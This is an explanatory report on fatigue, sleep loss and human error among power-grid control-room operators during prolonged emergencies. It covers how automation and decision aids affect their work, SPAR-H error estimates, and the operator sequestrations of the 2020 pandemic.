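# Operator fatigue and human error in prolonged power-grid emergencies, and what automation does about them

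## What grid operators do in an emergency, and the terms for fatigue, error and automation

System operators are the certified staff who monitor and direct a power grid from a control room around the clock. Their work matters most in an emergency, such as when a storm brings down lines, a large power plant fails, or a heat wave pushes demand beyond what the plants can supply. Many emergencies end within one shift. A prolonged emergency is an abnormal condition of the grid or its staffing that outlasts a shift, which adds the difficulty of giving operators time to sleep while still keeping the grid from collapsing.

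Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, caused by time awake, accumulated sleep loss, the time of day or time on a task. Grid companies already automate part of the work. Tired operators seem likely to gain the most from this help, though how far this holds depends on which part of the work the machine does and what is left for the operator when it makes an error or stops.

### Inside the control room

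Grid operators must keep generation matched to demand from second to second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its standard value, 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Operators must also hold voltage within a set band and keep the flow on every line and transformer below the level at which the equipment overheats. If a line exceeds its limit, protective devices disconnect it, and its power shifts to neighbouring lines. Those lines may then overload and disconnect too, which can turn a local fault into a regional blackout.

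ISO New England's *Running the Electric Power Grid* (2016) describes the jobs in the control room that directs the high-voltage system of six US states. The load operator reruns the software that balances supply and demand every 10 minutes and revises the instructions to power plants. The generation operator talks to the plants about what they can deliver and schedules emergency transfers of energy with other control centres. The security operator runs simulations every few minutes to see what would happen if any of several hundred components were lost, and tells transmission owners to switch lines in or out where necessary. A forecaster plans the next day, an administrator handles transfers with New York, Québec and New Brunswick, and a senior operator and a shift supervisor oversee the room. Many of these operators used to run power plants or nuclear submarines. They train for almost a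 year before they sit the certification exams of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability rules.

Utilities that deliver power to homes have control rooms too. *Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026), a profile by the union IBEW Local 1245, describes a dim, quiet room in Reno, Nevada, where some operators watch the high-voltage lines, others balance generation against demand, and others run the local network and guide repair crews by telephone. The crews work on equipment at about 14,000 to 500,000 volts. David Stone, a lead system operator there, said that when someone in the field sounds overwhelmed, the control room slows the job down.

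Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, found little automatic control in US transmission control rooms. People take most control actions and coordinate them through spoken "three-way" communication, in which one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is correct. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard legally requires power plants and local distribution companies to follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break a safety, equipment or legal requirement. The same standard requires each transmission company to assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues report that most do so every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the computer model if a run fails.

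In an emergency, operators do much the same tasks as usual but have less time for them. They normally start with remedies that cost nothing, such as switching in a capacitor (a device that raises local voltage) or a reactor (one that lowers it). If that fails, they turn to remedies that cost money, such as starting an expensive plant near the overloaded lines. The last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to save the rest of the grid. For limits whose breach could bring down a whole region, operators generally have 15 minutes to complete this sequence. They also have more calls to make, because they must warn neighbouring companies and their reliability coordinator, one of 18 organisations in North America with authority over a wide region. The shift supervisor has to keep management and federal agencies informed. ISO New England has a spare desk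 in its control room that it staffs only in emergencies and for training.

### Seconds, hours and weeks

Some emergencies end before operators can act. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid companies, reconstructs the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The first major group of generators disconnected at 12:32:57 because voltage had risen too high. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Reactors would have lowered the voltage, but about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was out of service at 12:32, and operators there connect reactors by hand, which they had no time to do. Automatic load shedding started but could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

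A rested crew would have done no better in those 24 seconds. Fatigue can matter in such a case only beforehand, in how operators have set up the grid, or afterwards, during the restoration, which took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain according to the trade outlet Digital Substation.

When an emergency lasts hours, operators have time to use judgement. In June 2022, record heat had already put a heavy load on Ohio's grid when thunderstorms with winds of 80 to 90 miles per hour knocked out more than 40 transmission lines. Anderson and colleagues treat the response as a success. The reliability coordinator had cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages beforehand, so the grid was stronger when the storm hit. After the first lines failed, operators studied the effects of further losses and shed 500 megawatts of load in advance to prevent a cascade. During restoration they stayed on the phone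 with the coordinator, checking equipment ratings and comparing their understanding of the grid's configuration before they changed anything. This work takes care and a lot of talking, and it gets harder towards the end of a night, but a fresh crew can normally take over when the shift ends.

In an emergency that lasts weeks, the weak point is the supply of rested crews. ISO New England has six teams that alternate 12-hour shifts. A week has 168 hours, so each team covers 28 of them on average, with the rest left for training and days off. If illness or dangerous roads reduced the six teams to three, each would cover 56 hours a week. Two teams would have to cover 84 hours each, with no day off. New operators need a year of training, so a company cannot replace missing staff within weeks. An epidemic or a war can therefore cause a staffing emergency in the control room while the grid runs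 normally, and each week of short sleep leaves the crew less able to deal with a fault.

### Fatigue, grogginess and stress

Fatigue "lacks a universally accepted objective definition", according to *Seafarer fatigue*, a 2026 review, so regulators and sleep researchers define it by its causes. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) lists these as sleep loss or extended wakefulness, circadian phase (the position of the body clock) and workload. For workers at US nuclear plants, the *Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations distinguish acute fatigue, caused within the past 24 hours, from cumulative fatigue, which builds up over successive days of inadequate rest. They treat the daily rise and fall of alertness as separate from both. An official fatigue assessment at such a plant must cover all three.

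For grid operators it helps to keep four sources apart, since different things relieve them.

Time awake is the number of hours since an operator last slept, and a good sleep resets it. An operator who got up at 7 a.m. and started a night shift at 7 p.m. without a nap has been awake for 21 hours at 4 a.m.

Sleep debt is sleep loss that accumulates over several days. Someone who sleeps five hours after each night shift may be badly impaired by the end of the week, even soon after waking. One long sleep may not clear the debt.

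The circadian low is the period, roughly 2 to 6 a.m., when the body clock makes people least alert. It affects even people who have slept well, although sleeping more beforehand makes those hours easier. The low passes in the morning, even for people who have not slept at all.

Time-on-task fatigue can occur without sleep loss. It builds up, day or night, in an operator who has sat at a busy desk for hours, and a break or a change of desk can relieve it. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, a 2024 review, attributes this kind of fatigue to long stretches of work without adequate breaks and reports that intense workloads make it worse.

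On the fourth night of a storm, an operator may be affected by all four at once. Researchers can still distinguish them. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* treats hours awake, accumulated sleep loss and body-clock phase as separate predictors of attention. The distinction matters to a grid company because a roster that limits shift length controls time awake fairly well but does little about the circadian low.

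Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows waking. Unlike ordinary tiredness, it eases the longer a person is awake, and performance is worst in the first minute. It usually clears in 15 to 30 minutes, according to Kovac and colleagues in *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* (2020), though some studies have found traces after two hours. They report that it is more severe when people wake between about 3 and 5 a.m., out of deep sleep, or with a sleep debt. These conditions apply to an operator whom a colleague wakes in a bunk near the control room to deal with a line failure. Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, tested 42 people after a night with nine hours in bed and again after a three-hour sleep that followed a night without any. Inertia was clearly stronger after the short sleep.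 Five minutes of breathing and muscle exercises on waking shortened reaction times by 49 milliseconds over the first 20 minutes, compared with a control group. The experiment was small and exploratory, and its tests measured simple attention, which is very different from diagnosing a grid fault. As a simpler safeguard, Kovac and colleagues suggest staggering naps during shifts so that someone is always fully awake for critical tasks.

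Acute stress is the body's short-lived response to a threat or a sudden demand. The heart beats faster, and attention narrows to whatever seems most urgent. Unlike fatigue, which builds up over the hours before an event, acute stress is a response to the event itself, so even a well-rested operator can be highly stressed. Stress also tends to raise arousal, while fatigue lowers it. A tired operator may therefore feel wide awake when the alarms start, even though adrenaline does not make up for lost sleep. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid company, trains its operators to manage both stress and fatigue during eight weeks of training a year (*What Happens in the Control Room*, 2026).

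### Knowing the grid, and getting it wrong

Operators need situation awareness before they can act well. *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* (Greitzer and Podmore, 2008) applies the standard definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next.

An example from Anderson and colleagues, set on an artificial model grid, illustrates the three levels. Three parallel lines connect two substations. The operator sees no alarms on the display, but does see that line 3 is out of service and that lines 1 and 2 each carry about 70% of their limit (perception). Nothing is overloaded, but neither line has enough spare capacity to take on the other's load (comprehension). If either failed, the other would have to carry 70 + 70 = 140% of its limit and would disconnect at once, perhaps starting a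 cascade (projection). The computer calculated an overload of 34.8%, close to the operator's mental estimate of 40%.

Experienced operators usually recognise a pattern from earlier events, think of one action that fits, and imagine its result, rather than comparing a list of options. They consider another action only if the first seems inadequate. The psychologist Gary Klein first described this kind of decision-making in firefighters. It is fast and usually works, but it depends on memory and on imagining consequences. Anderson and colleagues note that in unusual grid conditions operators find it very difficult to estimate the size of an effect, even when they know its direction.

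Human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, sort errors by comparing what a person meant to do with what the person did. When voltage is falling on a heavily loaded grid, for example, they would compare the operator's intended response with the action the operator took.

- A slip is a good plan badly carried out. The operator means to switch in a capacitor, selects the wrong row on the screen and switches out one that was already helping. Forgetting a step altogether, such as disconnecting a reactor as load climbs, is a close relative that researchers call a lapse.
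- A mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended. The operator changes the settings of a transformer (its "taps") in the belief that this will cure the low voltage. On a stressed grid it typically makes voltage less stable and can end in collapse.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Most US utilities forbid tap changes as a remedy for low voltage. An operator who knows this and makes one anyway, because starting another generator would take too long, commits a violation, quite possibly with the best of motives.

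Three-way communication is a good defence against slips, because the listener repeats the wrong line number and the speaker hears it. It does nothing against mistakes, because both parties can repeat a mistaken instruction word for word. Catching a mistake requires someone who has looked at the grid independently, which is one reason operators submit planned actions to the reliability coordinator for review.

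Greitzer and Podmore also caution about judging operators in hindsight. Investigators know the outcome and can easily list what the operator failed to notice, but at the time nothing may have distinguished the important reading from thousands of others. The same caution applies to fatigue, since an error by a tired operator does not establish that tiredness caused it.

### What machines can take over

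Control rooms use automation at four stages of the work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Alarm systems belong to the first stage. Even a small or medium-sized transmission company collects thousands of measurements every few seconds, far more than anyone could read, and an alarm processor picks out those that have crossed a limit. A failed alarm system is dangerous because operators come to assume that no alarms means no problems. NERC requires reliability coordinators to have a separate monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor has failed.

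A contingency analysis program starts from an estimate of the grid's present state, removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, recalculates the flows and voltages everywhere else, and repeats this for the next item on its list. For the western North American grid, one run can include more than 9,000 cases. The program flags a case as harmful if any equipment would exceed its rating or any voltage would leave its limits. The results will be wrong if the model shows a switch as closed when it is open. The usual method also assumes that the grid settles down after each loss, and it generally does not follow the further disconnections that the loss might cause.

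Recommended switching is an example of the third stage. When contingency analysis finds an overload, a program simulates opening or closing various lines and gives the operator a short list of moves that would fix it without causing another overload elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues described operators in 2024 as mostly doing this search themselves, using written procedures and further simulations. Choosing which power plant to run was already more automated, since dispatch software picks the cheapest suitable one.

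Automatic frequency control covers the last stage. Throughout the day, computers signal power plants to make tiny changes in output that hold the frequency steady, without anyone approving each signal. Operators step in when a sudden loss is too large for these adjustments.

The degree of automation is how much of this work, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. It rises when machines take over later stages and when they do more within a stage. Software that offers five switching options leaves more to the operator than software that offers one, and much more than software that acts unless someone objects. Software that diagnoses a problem or recommends an action is a decision aid, even if it can also carry out the action.

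Each step up the automation scale removes work from operators but adds the job of supervising the machine. Three terms describe how well people supervise automation.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Good operators constantly test their displays against rules of thumb. For example, if a line shows zero flow, they check whether its breaker is open. An operator who stops making these checks because the display has been right for months has become complacent. Rarely checking a very reliable system is not always complacent, since it can be a sensible use of attention. But operators know how reliable a tool has been in ordinary weather, and the model behind it may no longer fit in an emergency.

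Automation bias leads operators to follow automated advice that is wrong, or to miss a problem because the automation did not report it. In the first case, recommended switching might list a move that would overload a second line, and the operator makes it without checking. In the second, contingency analysis might work from a wrong switch position and find nothing harmful, and the operator overlooks signs of trouble on the wallboard. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a sound warning. Anderson and colleagues describe them as sceptical of new technology and liable to reject tools that do not suit the way they decide. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) studies operators in its own realistic control room. In *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid*, it gives its aim as "appropriate trust", with neither misuse nor disuse of the tools.

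Return-to-manual performance is how well an operator does a task unaided after the automation stops. Suppose contingency analysis fails during a storm, with one of the three parallel lines already out. The operator must now notice the 70% loadings, do the sum and recognize the danger without help, then do the same for every other weak point on the grid. An operator who made such estimates on every shift and used the program to check them will probably manage the important ones, but one who had only been reading the program's list must first work out what state the grid is in, while the storm continues to take out lines.

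## What long shifts and lost sleep do to operators' performance

Researchers have rarely measured how well tired grid operators do their work. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of utility staff and tests in the control rooms of industrial and nuclear plants, which show the effects of ordinary rosters, and from laboratory experiments on students and other volunteers who have gone a night or two without sleep.

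### What utility workers report

Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen at PNNL asked 20 control-room operators about weaknesses in the operator, the technology or how the two interact that can lead to error (*An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses*, 2022). The operators reported inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue as the most common during a shift. The three probably make each other worse. For example, inexperience adds to mental workload because a new operator has to work out what a veteran recognises at a glance. The ranking is rough because only 20 operators responded. Operators may also know that they are often tired without knowing how often tiredness causes their errors.

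The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran a much larger survey for *Fatigue Management in the Electric Utility Industry* (2019). It covered 1,375 workers at 20 sites of five US utilities. Managers reported that the typical shift while restoring power after a storm averaged 14.22 hours, and that the typical restoration lasted 71 hours. Someone who works one such shift a day has less than 10 hours to travel home, eat, sleep and return. Only 58% of sites gave people extra rest afterwards, and about a quarter had rules on working hours that went beyond the law.

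Of the workers, 72% reported that restoration work affected their decision-making, 71% their situation awareness and 69% their communication. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the questionnaire assumed that tiredness harmed performance and asked which aspects suffered most. The percentages are also so close together that many people may have ticked every box. And the sample mixed power plant staff, supervisors and field crews, many of whom work in heat and noise that control-room operators never face.

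### Twelve-hour shifts

Tests taken at work rely less on self-report. Rosa (1991), in *Performance, alertness, and sleep after 3.5 years of 12 h shifts*, followed control-room operators at a processing plant that had switched from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. Like grid operators, they watched panels and screens and solved problems. They had worked up to seven days in a row on the old roster, and usually worked three or four on the new one. During breaks, they took a short set of computer tests at the plant in the last weeks of the old roster, after seven months on the new one and again after 3.5 years. Fifteen operators completed the tests in all three periods, and 20 completed a questionnaire about their sleep.

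In one test, operators judged whether short statements about the order of two letters were true while also responding to sounds. They took 4.57 seconds per statement at baseline, 0.48 seconds longer after seven months of 12-hour shifts, and 1.57 seconds longer than baseline after 3.5 years. Their error rate rose by 0.3 percentage points with each hour on shift, whichever roster they worked. The four hours that a 12-hour shift adds to an eight-hour one therefore raised the error rate by only 1.2 points, but on night shifts those hours fell in the early morning, when scores were worst.

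After more than three years on the roster, the operators had still not learned to sleep better around it. At the start of a run of night shifts, they slept about 2.5 hours less than they had when working 8-hour day shifts, although the gap narrowed as the run went on. Their test scores did not fall much from the first shift of the week to the last. Without testing them on days off, Rosa could not tell whether they had recovered between shifts or had started the week tired and stayed that way.

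The study had no comparison group that stayed on 8-hour shifts, so ageing, changes at the plant or boredom with the tests could explain part of the slowdown. Some results did not get worse, including simple reaction time, which was 3 milliseconds faster at the end. Rosa knew of no major incident blamed on the longer shifts, but nobody had systematically checked the plant's records.

The operators admitted to being more tired but wanted to keep the roster, mainly because it gave them seven days off in a row every five weeks. Many grid control rooms accept the same trade-off. In a prolonged emergency, operators may keep the 12-hour shifts but lose the days off. Rosa's results therefore describe a crew's condition at the start of such an emergency and probably understate how tired it will be a few weeks later.

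### Quiet nights

Workload also affects how alert operators feel at night. For *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators* (2015), Jensen sat in a nuclear plant's control room through nine 8-hour shifts. Every 20 minutes, the reactor operators rated their recent workload from 0 to 12 and their current alertness from 1 to 9, with 5 meaning as alert as at the start of the shift, which produced 560 pairs of ratings. Alertness averaged 6.26 in the second half of the day shift and 4.83 in the second half of the night shift.

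Nineteen alertness ratings were as low as 2 or 3, a level at which Jensen saw operators struggling to stay awake. All of them came between 3 a.m. and 6:40 a.m., and 17 followed 20 minutes of light work. That count would mean little if almost every night were quiet, but across all the ratings from the second half of the night, each extra point of workload went with 0.37 more points of alertness. This amounts to a difference of about 2.2 points between having nothing to do (0) and being busy (6). Early in the day shift, however, busier operators felt slightly less alert.

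Jensen concludes that managers should keep night crews busy, but the data come from one plant, and the same person rated both workload and sleepiness at the same moment. A drowsy operator may put off optional tasks, so sleepiness could be causing the light workload. Jensen also measured how awake people felt, which is only loosely tied to how many errors they make. Still, if Jensen is right, software that takes over routine work at 4 a.m. could remove some of the work that keeps the operator awake.

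### Two nights without sleep

Angus and Heslegrave (1985), in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*, kept 12 students awake for 54 hours of almost continuous work in a simulated military command post. Each student worked alone, reading messages about a battle, answering questions about them, moving pins on a map and writing summaries. The researchers also gave them short tests throughout. Most earlier studies had tested people only occasionally, so they could rest between tests and make a special effort during them.

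The students' performance, as a percentage of their rested baseline, fell as follows:

| Task | First night | Second night |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a unit's name | 76% | 43% |
| Judging whether short statements are true | 57% | 26% |
| Translating map references into and out of code | 72% | 41% |
| Picking out slightly shorter tones | 66% | 38% |

The students set their own pace on the first three tasks, and they slowed down but made hardly any more errors. The tones came at fixed intervals, so the students could not slow down and missed tones instead.

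Grid operators can choose their pace for some work, such as preparing a planned outage, but in an emergency an operator who makes no mistakes can still fail by being slow. Suppose a rested operator needs 10 minutes to diagnose and fix an overload. At 57% of normal speed, the same work would take 10 / 0.57 = 17.5 minutes. NERC's rules allow at most 30 minutes to end a breach that threatens a wide area. If the first remedy failed, the rested operator would have 20 minutes left for another try, while a tired one would have only 12.5 minutes and would need 17.5. This is only an illustration, because the 57% figure comes from a task of judging statements about letters, which is a poor stand-in for diagnosing a grid.

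Performance dropped sharply in the early hours of the first night, stayed roughly level through the following day with little of the usual daytime recovery, and dropped again the second night. Short breaks made the students feel better at first but hardly helped by the second night. The students were women aged 19 to 24 with no experience of such work. Few operators would stay up for two nights, so the first night's results are more relevant. A long night shift after a day without a nap can leave an operator awake for close to 24 hours.

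### Tasks that survive a lost night

Harrison and Horne argued in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (2000) that sleep researchers had relied too heavily on dull tests, where tiredness shows up easily because people stop trying. On interesting tasks with clear rules, extra effort can make up for a lost night of sleep. People did about as well as usual on IQ tests and critical reasoning after 36 hours or more without sleep. They did worse when they had to deal with surprises, drop a failing plan, ignore distractions or explain something to someone else.

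Harrison and Horne's own experiment used a business game in which players promoted a product in an increasingly crowded market. After 36 hours awake, players kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier in the game and ended up bankrupt or close to it, while rested players did well. The tired players still scored normally on a 30-minute test of critical reasoning, so they could understand complicated written information but failed to act on it sensibly when the market changed.

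The review describes similar problems in teams. In a simulated artillery operation, soldiers lost track of critical tasks after about 36 hours and stopped updating their maps. In another experiment, one person described a route on a map by radio to a partner whose map didn't show it. Sleep-deprived pairs volunteered less information and reproduced the route less accurately. This is worrying for control rooms because the three-way communication used to catch misheard instructions can't reveal information that nobody mentions.

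Tired people also remembered events better than the times at which they happened, and they were more confident than rested people about uncertain answers. A tired operator handing over to the next shift may therefore describe the right events in the wrong order and feel sure of the account.

### When the rule changes

An experiment at Washington State University isolated one effect of sleep loss, difficulty changing course. Ferguson reports in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* that 26 healthy adults lived in a laboratory for six days, and 13 of them, chosen at random, went 62 hours without sleep. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. Correct responses to some numbers earned pretend money, while errors lost it. Both groups gradually learned which numbers to choose.

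The researchers then reversed the rule without warning, so numbers that had won money now lost it. Rested participants learned the new rule after 8 to 16 numbers. The sleep-deprived group had almost no success even after 40. Hans Van Dongen, who directs the university's sleep centre, concluded that a sleep-deprived brain "simply can't process feedback". That claim is too broad to rest on one rapid task and 13 people, particularly when they had gone without sleep for much longer than most operators ever will. But the difference between the groups was very large.

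Later work suggests that the problem may start sooner. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (2024) found that people used bad outcomes less effectively after only eight hours of sleep deprivation. Its results also suggest that poor attention to those outcomes may account for part of the effect.

In an emergency that lasts weeks, operators are more likely to sleep too little on many nights than to go a whole night without sleep. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* found that people on short sleep still responded to rewards but seemed to put less effort into combining results over time. An operator in this state might be encouraged by one good voltage reading and miss a slow decline over the past hour.

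### Does the need to revise a plan explain the results?

The laboratory findings appear to conflict. Harrison and Horne report that logical reasoning survives a lost night, yet it fell to 57% of normal in the command-post experiment. *The Impact of Sleep Disruption on Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of many studies and found that people do worse at complex tasks the longer they stay awake, after several short nights, and at the body clock's low point. But complex tasks seemed to suffer less than simple ones. *Sleep-deprivation effect on human performance* found an average difference of 0.63 standard deviations in reaction time, a simple measure. If reaction times are normally distributed, the average sleep-deprived person would be slower than nearly three-quarters of rested people.

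One possible explanation is that sleep loss does the most harm when people have to revise a plan. The Washington State experiment is the best evidence for this, since the task and the time pressure stayed the same and only the rule changed. The business game is also consistent with it. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, a 2023 paper, argues that tired people can still reason but have trouble linking a choice to its outcome, much as patients with certain kinds of memory damage do. This would explain why they can pass a reasoning test and still repeat a decision that has just failed.

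But the command-post students slowed down badly when they judged statements about letters, a task that gave them nothing to revise. Rosa's operators slowed on a similar test after ordinary working shifts. Harrison and Horne also cite a study of anaesthetists who, after a night on call, had no difficulty monitoring a patient's vital signs in simulated surgery but did poorly on the same kind of letter test. Boredom explains these results better than a failure to revise. An operator in Rosa's study typically took the tests dozens of times, which must have become tedious, while surgery usually holds a doctor's attention.

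The need to revise a plan therefore explains only part of the conflict. Tired people seem to do badly at dull tasks because their attention drifts, and at some interesting ones because they don't adjust when the situation changes. Average performance across many complex tasks can look reassuring if most of them are interesting and have stable rules, even when people fail completely at the few that require a change of course.

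Grid emergencies are seldom dull, so a tired operator may handle the first overload competently by following a written procedure. The greater danger comes later, if the remedy fails or a new reading contradicts the diagnosis, because the operator must then notice that the first choice was inadequate. Sleep loss appears to impair that step most. None of these experiments involved people running a grid, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a tired crew needs a rested person to question its diagnosis. A nap may not be enough, since Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, found that a short sleep after total sleep deprivation only partly restored decision-making.

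### Estimating a tired operator's chance of error

Safety engineers express such risks as a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one attempt. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, multiplies a base rate by factors for the conditions. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists these values and traces their origins. The base rate is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action such as operating a switch. The diagnosis figure comes from an older handbook's estimate for nuclear control-room staff who have 30 minutes to work out what has gone wrong.

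Take an operator who must find out why voltage keeps falling during a storm. High stress doubles the chance of error, and moderate complexity doubles it again:

0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04

A rested operator would therefore get the diagnosis wrong about once in 25 attempts. Now suppose that it is 4 a.m. and the operator has been awake for 21 hours. SPAR-H has a category called "degraded fitness", with a multiplier of 5, which brings the combined multiplier to 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. When three or more factors are adverse, the SPAR-H manual applies a correction that keeps the result from exceeding 1. With N as the base rate and M as the combined multiplier, the formula is:

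error probability = (N × M) / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

For the tired operator, this gives:

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 19 + 1) = 0.2 / 1.19 ≈ 0.17

A fatigued operator would make about one error in six attempts, roughly four times the rested rate. Both figures apply when the operator has no decision aid, no colleague catches the error and there is enough time. If time were barely adequate, SPAR-H would multiply the risk by 10, twice its multiplier for fatigue.

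Very little evidence supports the fatigue multiplier. According to Boring and Blackman, the method's developers had "little empirical evidence" for separate levels of fitness when they wrote the first version in 1995, and they chose a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25 for anyone whose fitness was in doubt. A 1999 revision treated an unfit person as certain to fail and added a category for degraded fitness with a multiplier of 5, slightly above the value suggested by another method, HEART. Boring and Blackman cite no experiment on tired operators to support the multiplier of 5. The tired operator's error probability would be about 0.07 if the true multiplier were 2, and 0.29 if it were 10.

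The other multipliers are also questionable. The 1995 version combined complexity, stress and workload in one factor, so doubling the risk once for stress and again for complexity may partly count the same difficulty twice. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. A single value for fatigue also does not account for differences between kinds of diagnosis. The laboratory results suggest that a multiplier near 1 might suit a familiar problem with a clear procedure, while 5 could be far too low for an operator who has to abandon a wrong diagnosis.

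*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method developed by the Commission's staff. It treats mental fatigue separately from time pressure and stress, and adds the effects of such factors where SPAR-H multiplies them. In SPAR-H's values, stress and complexity each add 1 to the base multiplier of 1, and fatigue adds 4. Combining them by addition would therefore give 0.01 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 0.07 for the same tired operator, less than half of 0.17.

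## Grid operators who lived at work during the 2020 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 threatened to leave grid companies short of healthy operators while their lines and power plants worked normally. A few companies responded by sequestering control-room staff, housing them at or near the workplace and cutting them off from outside contact. Operators in New York lived in trailers for about eight weeks, and a team at PJM spent nearly 11 weeks in isolation. The companies' accounts contain no measurements of sleep, alertness or errors, so the closest evidence comes from astronauts and others who ran a simulated life-support system during long isolation.

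### Eight weeks in trailers

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the state's grid from two control centres near Albany. According to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), a retrospective based on two operators' memories, 37 volunteers moved into trailers at the two sites on 23 March 2020. They were 31 operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers, and all had just tested negative for the virus. One group lived at the main control centre and worked nights, while the other lived at the backup centre and worked days, so the two shifts did not have to meet.

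NYISO had kept a plan for this for almost a decade. Its chief executive, Richard Dewey, said in Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* that a company that waits too long loses the chance to decide. He gave the volunteers no end date. Operators are hard to replace, partly because they must master software that presents tens of thousands of readings, updated every six seconds. If NYISO had lost both control centres, the utility Con Edison would have taken over the southern half of the state and National Grid the northern half, an arrangement they practise every year.

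That March, POWER's *NYISO Workers Now Living at Grid Control Centers* reported that each trailer housed two people and had a kitchen, a bathroom and propane heating. Everyone worked 12-hour shifts, kept six feet apart and avoided sharing computer terminals. They ate frozen pot pies for a few days before the caterers could provide fresh meals. Off shift, people at the backup centre watched television, played cards around propane heaters and, when the weather improved, played games outside. Families could visit on Thursdays if they stayed on the other side of the gate. Nial Clauson, one of the two operators in the retrospective, said that living together was not a great shock because they had already spent so many 12-hour days in the same room.

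These accounts leave out how many days off the operators had, which probably mattered more to their fatigue than the length of the shift. Staffing one desk for 12 hours a day takes 84 hours of work a week. If 15 operators at one site shared seven desks, each would have worked 84 × 7 / 15 = 39 hours a week, an ordinary working week. With 12 desks, each would have worked 67 hours, or between five and six 12-hour shifts. The eight weeks could therefore have been fairly restful or very tiring, depending on how many desks the operators had to staff.

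### PJM's third control room

PJM, the largest US grid company, serves 65 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. In late March 2020 it was moving its control-room staff from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. It also turned its training simulator into a third control room, in addition to the two it always runs. PJM's *2020 in Review* says that the first sequestration there lasted from 11 April to 23 June, when tests for the virus were scarce, and that a second began in early December.

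PJM and NYISO seem to have used sequestration differently. In New York, the volunteers ran the grid day and night. PJM says it isolated one team in the new control room while the other two rooms stayed in use, which would have preserved at least one healthy crew if the virus had spread through the others.

Some of PJM's volunteers stayed for up to 10 weeks. According to PJM, senior vice president Michael Bryson told federal energy regulators in July 2020 that the volunteers had needed a COVID-19 test only at the start, but that moving people in and out would require many more tests. The shortage of tests made it harder to give operators a rest, because anyone who relieved them might bring in the virus.

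PJM also trained former control-room staff and recent retirees to stand in for the regular operators, according to Emanuel Bernabeu, a PJM director, in IEEE-USA InSight. Training could not give them all the knowledge that comes with experience, and PJM began to research software that could guide them.

### Shorter stays and ordinary commutes

BC Hydro, the utility that runs most of British Columbia's grid, replaced its sequestered operators with a fresh group every 10 days. Brett Hallborg, who managed the company's control centres, described the arrangement to Sakr (2022) in *Pandemic Response Part 1*, a Western Power Pool podcast episode. The operators were volunteers who lived in recreational vehicles and worked 12-hour shifts, some of them for 10 nights in a row. Managers did not want people in certain roles working that many consecutive nights, so those operators worked about five days,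 had 24 hours off and then switched to nights. That shortened the run of nights but left only a day for the body clock to adjust.

The site's electrical connections could not power air conditioning in the vehicles, which was one reason the arrangement ended sooner than Hallborg wanted. Heat is a particular problem for night workers, who have to sleep through the warmest part of the day.

Most utilities let their operators go home. California's grid company kept the staffs of its two control centres apart, and Texas's grid company alternated shifts between its main and backup control rooms. Alberta's grid company turned a training room into a third control room for the night shift and banned face-to-face handovers, which kept crews separate without housing them on site.

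Commuting operators had to wear masks where they could not keep their distance, which was also tiring. Cullen Ritchie, an operations supervisor at Tacoma Power in Washington State, told Sakr that masks muffled speech and that operators who spent much of the day on the telephone and radio felt exhausted by the end of a shift. Muffled speech also weakens three-way communication.

### Lower demand, higher voltage

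As offices and factories closed, New York's daily peak demand fell to around 15,000 megawatts. Scott Heinbach, the other operator in the NYISO retrospective, said the control room's operators had never really seen daytime demand that low. At PJM, daily peaks fell by 8 to 10% through April and by 12 to 14% in early May.

Low demand makes some work easier. Lines carry less power, so fewer come close to overheating, and the grid has more spare generation if a plant fails. Maintenance also declined, because the companies that own lines and power plants were protecting their crews. Bernabeu reports about 37% fewer scheduled outages at PJM that spring. Operators normally have to study each outage in advance and direct the switching, so each postponed job reduced their workload, at least until the autumn.

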